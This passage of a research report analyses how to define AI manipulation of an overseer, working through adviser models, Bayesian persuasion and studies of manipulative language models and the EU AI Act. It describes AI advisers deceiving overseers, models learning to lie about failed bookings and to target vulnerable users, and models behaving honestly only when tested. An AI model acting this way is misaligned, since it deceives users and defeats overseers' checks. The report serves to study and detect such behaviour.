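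The second premise needs more care because the two advisers in the plan-approval case have slightly different diagrams. The plan's quality directly affects the shared-payoff adviser's earnings but not the approval-paid adviser's. A definition that relied on this extra arrow would not reliably separate conviction from steering, because a steering adviser can have the arrow too. Suppose a third adviser earns 1 when the overseer approves a good plan and 0.5 when she approves a bad one. With a trusting overseer, it earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average by always reporting "good" and only 0.3 by reporting truthfully.

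This third adviser has the same diagram as the shared-payoff adviser. When the plan is good, each earns 1 if she believes the report and 0 if she believes the opposite, so their incentives are the same size. Compared with a policy of always reporting "bad", each intends her approval. But they would give opposite reports about a bad plan.

The recommender described by Ward and colleagues gives a similar result without any change in payoffs. Its helpful and manipulative policies belong to the same model, so they share a diagram and an incentive, and both earn 1. Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender intends the user to watch under the manipulative policy. They don't say whether it also does under the helpful policy, but the same calculation applies. If the reference policy is to show everyone comedy, it earns 0.5, but it would earn 1 if the users who prefer drama were going to watch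 anyway. The recommender therefore intends those users to watch under both the helpful and the manipulative policy.

The premise depends on the reference policy. If the reference is truthful reporting, the third adviser intends only the approval of bad plans, which no longer matches any outcome the shared-payoff adviser intends. An auditor who chose that reference would already have decided which policy was honest.

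Experimental evidence also suggests that good and bad methods of persuasion can earn the same reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a courtroom game based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model, the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, the juror, to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a stubborn juror that started at 0.1, 100 steps of training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims grew from about one per game to more than six.

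Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief had some of the strongest associations, but several strategies that they class as acceptable, including logical appeals, also had positive associations. They conclude that a reward for changing beliefs does not distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones. These are correlations, and the juror was a language model, so they do not show how well each strategy would work on a person. The classification is also debatable because it counts anchoring as acceptable, although anchoring relies on a well-known bias in human judgement.

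The third premise is true by logic, because a verdict that depends only on three facts cannot differ when those facts are the same. Avoiding the conclusion requires a definition that also depends on something else, such as whether her belief is true, how she reached it, or what the adviser would have reported about another plan. The argument therefore applies only to definitions based entirely on incentives and intended results.

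The two advisers seem to deserve the same verdict if we judge only the overseer's decision. Steering concerns why the adviser spoke, whereas conviction concerns why she changed her mind. If most advisers are honest, she has the same good reason to believe a report of "good" whichever adviser sent it. But she also has to decide whether to trust the adviser's next report, and for that she needs to know how the adviser chooses what to tell her.

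### Selective reporting under an announced rule

An adviser can influence an overseer for its own benefit even when the overseer knows exactly what the adviser is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates her beliefs correctly. The best design for the prosecutor still leads her to convict 60% of defendants.

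The same numbers fit the plan-approval case. Suppose the adviser rewarded for approval announces a binding rule to report "good" for every good plan and for 3 in 7 bad ones. Good plans account for 0.3 of all cases, and bad plans reported as "good" account for 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. A plan reported as "good" therefore has a 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 probability of being good, which is just enough for the overseer to approve it. After a report of "bad", she is certain that the plan is bad.

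| What the overseer knows the adviser will do | Share of plans she approves | Share of approved plans that are good | Overseer gets | Adviser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "good" | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Report "good" for all good plans and 3 in 7 bad ones | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Report truthfully | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No rule could get the adviser more than 0.6. Because she updates correctly, her probabilities after the reports must average the 0.3 she started with. She approves only when her probability is at least 0.5. If she approves a share q of all plans, 0.5q can be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6.

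*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the rule from the prosecutor's side. It starts with a perfect investigation, which puts every guilty defendant in a "convict" group and every innocent one in an "acquit" group. It then moves innocent defendants into the "convict" group until the judge would be equally willing to convict or acquit everyone in it. According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the judge goes along with this because a prosecutor who sometimes concedes that a defendant is innocent earns trust, which makes the doubtful accusations more convincing. Similarly, the adviser's recommendations are credible because it exposes 4 in 7 bad plans.

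The reports make the overseer's beliefs more accurate, but she gains nothing from them on average. When she rejects a plan, she does what she would have done without an adviser, and when she approves one, approval is worth exactly as much to her as rejection. The error in her beliefs is the average squared difference between her probability that a plan is good and the truth, counting a good plan as 1 and a bad one as 0. This error falls from 0.21 without a report to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15 under the announced rule.

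The adviser must be unable to break its rule, because whenever the rule requires it to report "bad", it would earn more by reporting "good". If the person it advises trusted it to follow the rule and it always reported "good", she would approve every plan and get −0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitments exist in practice. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before it begins.

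An overseer could get a similar guarantee by watching the adviser run a test that every good plan passes and 3 in 7 bad plans also pass. The adviser would then tell her only that a plan had passed, which would always be true. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of influence, where selective disclosure changes a person's decisions even though every disclosed fact is true.

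Kamenica and Gentzkow do not discuss whether the judge is deceived, and the answer depends on what counts as a belief. Suppose the adviser reports a bad plan as "good" and the overseer approves it. If belief means acceptance, as in the definition of deception used earlier, she believes the plan is good, because she approves it and would have rejected it if she had known it was bad. The adviser does not believe the plan is good, and it intends her approval, compared with truthful reporting. It therefore deceives her in half of the cases where she approves a plan, even though she knows its rule.

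If belief means *credence*, the probability she assigns to a statement, she is not deceived. Her credence is 0.5, and exactly half of the plans with this report are good, so she would bet on the plan at fair odds. None of the works that define deception causally develops this reading, but it seems to describe her situation better. She has reason to complain that the adviser withheld what it knew, but not that it gave her a false picture.

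The two readings can disagree even when her credence is above 0.5, the point at which she is indifferent. For example, if the adviser reported 40% of bad plans as "good", her credence after such a report would be 0.3 / 0.58, or about 52%, and she would strictly prefer to approve.

The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model's sender as someone who may choose information with the "intent of manipulating" the receiver's action. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which applies the model to self-driving cars, praises its "inherent transparency". Both descriptions are accurate, because the adviser hides nothing about its method but chooses it only to win approval. The overseer's change of mind is therefore both a correct response to evidence and a case of steering.

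### Five cases compared

In the remaining case, a well-meaning adviser uses a bad method. The overseer has grown attached to a bad plan and will approve it even if the report is "bad". The shared-payoff adviser knows that approving it would reduce her payoff by 1. It describes a real disaster that has nothing to do with the plan's faults, which frightens her into making the right decision, rejecting the plan, without a good reason.

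The table applies each definition to all five cases. "Yes" means the case meets the definition's condition. These verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since the cases are invented. In the column for the announced rule, the plan is bad and the adviser reports "good".

| Condition | Truthful shared-payoff adviser | Approval-paid adviser, bad plan | Approval-paid adviser, good plan | Announced rule | Well-meaning adviser that frightens her |
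|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence her state of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to produce her decision | Yes, for some references | Yes | Yes, for some references | Yes | Yes |
| Deception about the plan (belief as acceptance) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deception about the plan (belief as credence) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Benefit to the adviser from a fault in her thinking | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
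| Influence that depends on her not knowing the adviser's reward | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to whether she is given reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Movement away from the choice she would endorse | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some verdicts depend on assumptions. The row on faults in her thinking is based on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, and its verdicts depend on the assumption that trusting a report does not bypass rational deliberation. In the row on hidden influence, the only test is whether she knows how the adviser earns its reward. If the adviser also had to reveal its technique, the frightening story might count as hidden. The verdicts in the last row depend on the assumption that she reflects on everything the adviser saw, and the verdict on the announced rule is based only on the single bad plan. Over all plans, she makes the wrong choice 30%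 of the time with or without the rule.

The first two rows illustrate the negative argument, since neither condition excludes any of the five cases. Klenk's indifference condition is the only one that excludes the truthful adviser and applies to the other four cases, although whether it applies to the approval-paid adviser's true report depends on comparing whole policies.

Some people will not want a definition that condemns all four cases, since the overseer agreed to the announced rule and the frightening story saved her from a loss. The story is still worrying because a technique that works through fear may influence her even after she has found the adviser's reports to be false and stopped trusting it. If the adviser's goals later diverged from hers, she would have little protection.

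### Repairs and what they require

The definitions could be improved in several ways, but an overseer can use an improvement only if she or someone she trusts can check whether its condition holds. The calculations below are new applications of the definitions to the plan-approval case.

#### A path through reasons and a path around them

A single node for the overseer's state of mind combines the evidence she considers with the effects of fear, flattery or fatigue. One could split it into two nodes, one for that evidence and one for everything else that influences her. A nested counterfactual would then measure how much of the adviser's gain passes through each node.

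In the frightening case, the adviser gets 0 because she rejects the plan. If her fear had stayed at the level a plain report would have produced, she would have approved the plan and the adviser would have got −1. The adviser's whole gain of 1 therefore comes from influence that bypasses her reasons. A path-specific objective that treated only her fear as delicate would remove the incentive to frighten her. It would still leave the adviser an incentive to inform her, unlike the version Sahbane and colleagues tested, which cut off all influence on the other player's decision.

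This repair does not affect the case of the announced rule or that of the adviser rewarded for approval, whose false report influences the person entirely through the evidence she considers. It also needs a detailed model of the person. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because many interactions contain both. In a long conversation, fear may change which questions the person asks, and so which evidence she hears. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step.

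An overseer who reasons less well than the adviser may also mistake a bad argument for a good one. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies a sender who tries to change a receiver's beliefs about what causes what. In some cases, the sender can expose a fault in the receiver's causal model and then get the receiver to accept another faulty model. An adviser could similarly refute an overseer's mistaken doubts about a plan and then give her an equally mistaken reason to approve it. She would experience this as learning from an argument, although only the refutation would be correct.

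#### Messages that respond to facts, not weaknesses

This requirement leads to two tests. The first changes the plan but not the overseer, to see whether the report follows the facts. The second changes the overseer but not the plan, to see whether the adviser exploits who she is.

The approval-paid adviser fails the first test because it reports "good" for every plan. It can pass the second because it gives every overseer the same report. The well-meaning adviser passes the first test because it warns only about bad plans, but it fails the second because it tells the frightening story only to someone a plain warning would not sway.

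The adviser's announced rule depends partly on the facts, but also on the overseer's standard for approval. Suppose she approves only if her probability that a plan is good is at least 0.6. The adviser now does best to call 2 in 7 bad plans good, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The adviser is more honest only because she is harder to convince. She approves half of all plans and gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. If she first announces that she will approve only when she is certain, and keeps to it, the adviser does best to report truthfully and she gets the full 0.3. A stricter standard can therefore protect her even if she can't judge plans herself, provided that she sets it first and can verify the adviser's rule.

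Wei and colleagues found that the listener made a comparable difference. After 100 training steps, models trained against a neutral juror used false information in 73% of games, while those trained against a stubborn juror used it in nearly all games. The evidence available to the prosecutor was fixed for each case, so the facts of the trials do not explain the difference.

An overseer who reasons less well than the adviser could still run the second test, because she would not need to know whether the plan was good. She could present the same plan to several copies of the adviser, appearing cautious to one, impatient to another and anxious to a third, and check whether the recommendation changes. Changes in the explanation are harder to interpret, because a good teacher also adapts to the listener. The adviser could be correcting a misunderstanding or exploiting her anxiety, and its words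 may not show which.

#### True belief

Requiring that the overseer end up with a true belief rules out the false report about a bad plan. If belief means acceptance, it also rules out the bad plans she approves under the announced rule. But it permits both the frightening story and the true report from the adviser who is paid for approval, because she is right about the plan in both cases.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, lists reliance on the concept of false belief as a shortcoming of its own definition of deception. The overseer also cannot apply the requirement herself, because she does not know which plans are good. She may later learn how approved plans turned out, but usually not whether the plans she rejected would have succeeded.

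She can still check some claims against a record. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so Wei and colleagues could count fabrications by having another model compare the prosecutor's claims with that list. Asking the persuader itself was less reliable. When they asked models at different stages of training about the same fabricated claims, the later versions were worse at recognising them as false. The models made more mistakes when asked during the courtroom game than when asked separately, so some fabrications may have been errors instead of deliberate lies. A check against a record would catch both, but it would miss an adviser that selected only true facts.

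*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about audiences in general. If people cannot screen out inaccurate claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on those who build and deploy the systems than on the audience. The paper also suggests that AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate and rebut its claims. When the audience is an overseer, the requirement of true belief therefore mainly constrains developers, who may be able to train and test the adviser on plans of known quality.

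#### Informed assent

Another possibility is to permit influence only if the overseer understands how it works and accepts it. The truthful adviser would pass this test. The adviser rewarded for approval would fail even when its report was true, because its influence depends on her not knowing about its reward. Whether the frightening story passes depends on whether she would agree in advance to be frightened out of a mistake.

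The announced rule easily meets the standard of informed assent, because she knows the rule, understands why the adviser chose it and can ignore it without losing anything. Yet the adviser doubles its earnings and she gains nothing. Informed assent therefore protects her from being misled but does not guarantee that the advice is useful.

The overseer would need a disclosure that is both true and specific. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared two warnings. The general one told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The specific one also told them which side the model had instructions to promote. A comparably specific warning would tell the overseer that her adviser earns a reward whenever she approves.

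Disclosure can also be used to persuade. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, taught language models to state, within the conversation, how likely they were to be honest or dishonest. The models chose these odds to make acceptance as likely as possible, without being bound by any earlier commitment. In one set of tests, other language models accepted DeepSeek-V3.1's proposals 98% of the time when it stated such odds with explicit calculations, compared with 58% for a simpler approach. When neither side received the probabilities and payoffs in advance, the rates were 87% and 84%. An overseer who hears such an admission still has to find out whether it is true.

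She must also be able to work out what a disclosure implies. Suppose the adviser truthfully announces that it reports "good" for every good plan and for 6 in 7 bad ones. Then only a third of the plans it recommends are good, so she should reject them all. If she takes the admission as a sign of honesty and follows the recommendations, she gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Her assent would be informed in that nobody hid anything from her, but she would not have understood what she agreed to.

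#### The adviser's policy across states

The most direct fix is to compare what the adviser reports about good plans with what it reports about bad ones. All the advisers that report on quality call every good plan good. The shared-payoff adviser calls no bad plans good, the adviser under the announced rule calls 3 in 7 of them good, and the approval-paid adviser calls all of them good. This comparison reveals the problem with the approval-paid adviser's true report. It does not detect the frightening story, because that adviser frightens the overseer only about bad plans. Varying the overseer as well as the plan would detect it.

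Sahbane and colleagues' check for deception already works this way, going through every setting of a small game. In practice, someone would have to test the adviser on a sample of plans known to be bad. One such plan is enough to expose an adviser that always reports "good". An adviser that calls 3 in 7 bad plans good would have a (4/7)⁶, or 3.5%, chance of reporting "bad" for all of six test plans. For an adviser that misreports only 5% of bad plans, it would take 59 test plans to reduce the chance of passing to below 5%.

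An overseer who reasons less well than her adviser has an advantage here, because it is often easier to put a flaw into a plan than to find one. She could remove an essential safety measure from a plan that seems sound and ask the adviser to report on it. She would already know the right answer, so she wouldn't have to judge the adviser's argument.

The test is informative only if the adviser treats test plans like real ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and an adviser that can do so may be honest only when tested. The test is also limited to flaws that she, or someone helping her, understands. An adviser could report all of those truthfully and still recommend plans whose faults are too subtle for her to have invented. A perfect test record would therefore be little evidence about the plans for which she most needs advice.

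## How manipulation is defined in tests of current models and in EU law

The definitions in earlier sections assume that someone knows what reward a system receives, what it would otherwise have done and which beliefs are true. Researchers who test real language models rarely know all of this, so they measure what they can. Most create the incentive by giving the model a hidden goal in its instructions. They then look for manipulative techniques in its replies, or for changes in the people who read them.

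Five studies from 2026 work this way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, people talked to a model with a hidden goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* added a warning for about half of the participants. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with a simulated user. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only the model's replies.

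| Study | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Effect | Comparison with rational persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Set by prompt | Not measured | Goal always hidden | Beliefs and actions of real people | No, one-sided information cards |
| Shen and colleagues | Set by prompt | Not measured | Goal hidden, or no goal | Beliefs of real people | No, a neutral assistant |
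| Yue and colleagues | Set by prompt | Inferred partly from visible reasoning | Scored as part of some strategies | Resistance of a simulated user | No |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Set by prompt | Taken from the model's own plan | Varied by disclosure | Beliefs of real people | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Set by prompt, compared with no goal | Not measured | Varied by instruction | Not measured | Yes, replies that argue from the merits |

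### Changes in what people believe and do

The definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, given in the first section, requires manipulation to be deliberate, but the study does not measure whether the model manipulates deliberately. The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Separately, they measured whether people changed their minds or acted differently.

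The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. A second group talked to a version that had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive, and was not told to use manipulative cues. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

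In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed people's policy views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

One explanation is that much of the persuasion came from ordinary argument. The experiments cannot confirm this, because no group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly for the same side. The paper calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. If an overseer changed their mind, the measure would rise equally whether the model had convinced them with honest argument or manipulated them.

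The experiments measured actions as well as ratings. For example, participants could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment for a cause. These actions are closer to belief as acceptance than ratings are.

Shen and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers her away from rational thinking. They treat hiddenness, exploitation and personal targeting as matters of degree, not as requirements. In their study, 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, harmful in two and beneficial in two, and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. In the other two conditions, a neutral assistant set out pros and cons.

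Participants changed their ratings by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, counting changes in either direction. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that they moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14. When the researchers asked language models to predict each person's new rating directly, the correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

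A detector of manipulative language therefore does not measure how much anyone was influenced. Part of the mismatch may arise because the outcome was the size of the belief change, which is the same whether someone moves towards the model's position or away from it. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that some behavioural effects of manipulative framing persisted a week later.

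### Telling people about the hidden goal

The DISARM experiment comes closest to testing covertness directly. All 488 participants asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice. After the model's third reply, the interface began labelling manipulative tactics for 238 of them, explaining how the tactics work and naming the incentive they might serve. Participants who saw these labels moved 3.3 points towards the model's objective, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who did not.

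Most of the model's influence thus depended on people not knowing what it was doing, as does that of the adviser rewarded for approval. But the labels both revealed a goal and warned people that the model could be manipulative, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It also had no honest adviser, and the same warnings might have made people reject good advice from one. That would leave an overseer with a truthful adviser worse off.

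The labels were accurate because the model had to choose at most one tactic and one incentive before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. The researchers had first tried to infer both from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated classifier barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. The paper leaves open how to build such an interface for a system that does not reveal its plan.

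### Replies that exploit a weakness

Jiang and colleagues obtained better agreement with a narrower definition. The shop and company assistants they study have a goal from their operator that the customer cannot see. They count it as manipulation when that goal causes the assistant to use the customer's disclosed vulnerability as a reason to take the operator's preferred option. They do not count sympathy for the customer's situation or a sales pitch based on what the options offer.

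In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

The advice a model gives without a goal works like a reference policy. Jiang and colleagues first recorded which of two options each model reliably preferred, then made the other option the operator's goal. They also paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Their measure of targeting is

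τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control),

where e is the share of replies that use the customer's stated situation as a lever. Suppose the goal raises this share from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 3% to 11% for the others. Then τ is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever the goal does to every customer alike.

The study covered 15 models, 540 everyday decisions and 619,600 replies. Across the nine open-weight models, an openly worded instruction raised the share of replies that pushed the operator's option from 13.9% to 54.1%. Targeting was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress, but −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject. GPT-6.1-sol, however, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the wording of the instruction.

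Only this study of the five compares exploitation with persuasion on the merits. Small language models trained for the task distinguished the two with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and up to 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models asked to judge the replies reached at most 62%.

It was harder to tell whether the operator's goal had caused a model to push an option, because models sometimes do this without being told to. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a push caused by a goal above one that arose without a goal. Guessing would score 50%. The detector scored about 94% for openly instructed models. When the operator had told the model to hide its goal and sound balanced, the score fell to 61% for open-weight models and 53% for closed ones. Training the detector on several styles of instruction raised the score for closed models to 84%,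 so hidden goals do leave detectable signs, but an auditor needs examples of similar concealment to find them.

The operator's goal always contradicts the model's own advice, so the study never tests cases where the two agree, which matter for overseers. The approval-paid adviser's true report about a good plan is one example.

### Intent in transcripts and in visible reasoning

Yue and colleagues include intent in their definition of manipulation, which is strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation to move someone towards the manipulator's predefined goals. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and 15 strategies, including flattery, fabrication and deliberately holding back ability. Thirteen models each played an assistant in every scenario, with an objective hidden from the simulated user. Another model, GPT-4o, played the user and scored each strategy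 from 0 to 10.

The judge read the assistant's written reasoning as well as its replies, because the reasoning can reveal strategic aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four despite similar general ability, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that training can separate capability from manipulation. Higher manipulation scores were associated with lower resistance from the simulated user (correlation −0.89). This is weak evidence about people, because the simulated user was a language model.

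DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics also changed sharply when the researchers gave it more benign or more malicious instructions, which shows that its behaviour depends on its objective. To apply the behavioural test of intent, the researchers would also have to guarantee the outcome and check whether the manipulation stopped.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) leave intent out of their definition of deception in *ASSERT*, a method for auditing AI systems that specifies every measurement choice in writing. Deception in conversation is their main example. They considered limiting it to strategic falsehoods but rejected this because a transcript alone does not reveal intent. Under their definition, a system deceives if what it conveys, including through misleading omissions, conflicts with a fixed set of reference material or claims more support than that material gives. The error must also be serious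 enough that correcting it could change the user's understanding or decision.

This choice is reasonable because no judge could find different intentions in the two advisers' identical reports about a good plan. The audit would detect the false report about a bad plan if the reference material showed that the plan was bad.

Even with intent left out, the verdicts depended on which model was the judge. One judge found that 80% of the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 complied with the rules, and another found that 95% did. The ranking of systems also changed with the judge. GPT-5.5 gave itself 82% and Claude Opus 4.7 64%, while Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 80% and itself 97%. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a gap between two systems means little if another reasonable way of measuring would shift the results by more than that gap.

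Yue and colleagues look for evidence of intent in a model's reasoning, but this evidence is becoming weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In the studies above, researchers gave the model its hidden goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead let the incentive come from training. They rewarded language models, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for positive ratings from simulated users, and never told the models to manipulate anyone.

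The models learned to do so in several settings. In one, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users tended to give it bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

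Most real users would not reward that, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged harmful behaviour only among them. In one comparison, it gave opposite kinds of advice in two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character. The second test proposed in the previous section, which changes the person but not the facts, would detect this behaviour.

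When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests did not detect the harmful behaviour, and the trained model scored the same on benchmarks for flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

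This is good evidence that an incentive to influence people can produce targeted manipulation without any instruction to manipulate. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because language models simulated the users and the researchers chose which users would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the behavior. They also note that a system usually knows less about a paid rater than about a user it talks to. An overseer who discusses plans with an AI adviser is more like the user, because she gives it information about herself.

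When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often wrote that it was willing to manipulate users for their own good. The model had learned to give such advice because it earned good ratings, although its reasoning, read literally, would suggest a benevolent motive. The researchers do not draw firm conclusions about intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

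Later experiments have trained models on the approval of whole audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the other harmful behaviours they measured increased in both models, but often by less than two percentage points. Fabrication grew much more with training in the courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues.

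### The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

EU law must define manipulation for courts and regulators, who usually cannot rerun a conversation under different conditions. Article 5 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

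A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it can apply on the basis of either a system's objective or its effect, and it has the same condition of significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. Severe poverty could qualify as such a situation, but the list does not include temporary anxiety, which the assistants in the study by Jiang and colleagues also exploited.

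Intent matters less under the Act than the word "purposefully" suggests. The Commission's 2021 draft covered techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, while the final text covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting it. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm. An objective resembles what Ashton calls direct intent, but a regulator who can prove the effect need not show that anyone aimed at it or foresaw it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* accordingly reads the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

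"Purposefully" still describes the technique, but with software it is harder to tell whose purpose counts. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word broadly enough to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it. On this reading, the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues could be purposefully deceptive even if its developers wanted an honest one. The Act does not mention incentives, but evidence that a system's reward depended on changing people's decisions would help show what its techniques were for.

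The Act does not require manipulation to be covert either. Recital 29 includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the ban could apply to someone like the colleague who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban and describe it as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. This distinction resembles the one between manipulation and rational persuasion, which most of the five studies did not test.

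The condition about decisions people would not otherwise have made requires a baseline for comparison, which the Act does not specify in detail. In the plan-approval case, the overseer would have rejected every plan without an adviser. When the adviser rewarded for approvals gives her a false report about a bad plan, it changes that decision and impairs her ability to make an informed one, so the ban could apply if her loss were significant. When the plan is good, both advisers change her decision but neither harms her, so the ban does not apply. It also does not apply when the well-meaning adviser frightens her out of a bad plan, because this prevents a loss. The ban therefore excludes much of what this report calls steering, including steering that a more careful overseer would want to know about.

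The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), but it did not postpone the ban. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

Experiments can supply only part of the evidence such a case would need. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, so it measured small stand-ins, such as a decision to give up part of a bonus. A regulator would have to find significant harm in real use, or argue from these small effects that it was reasonably likely.
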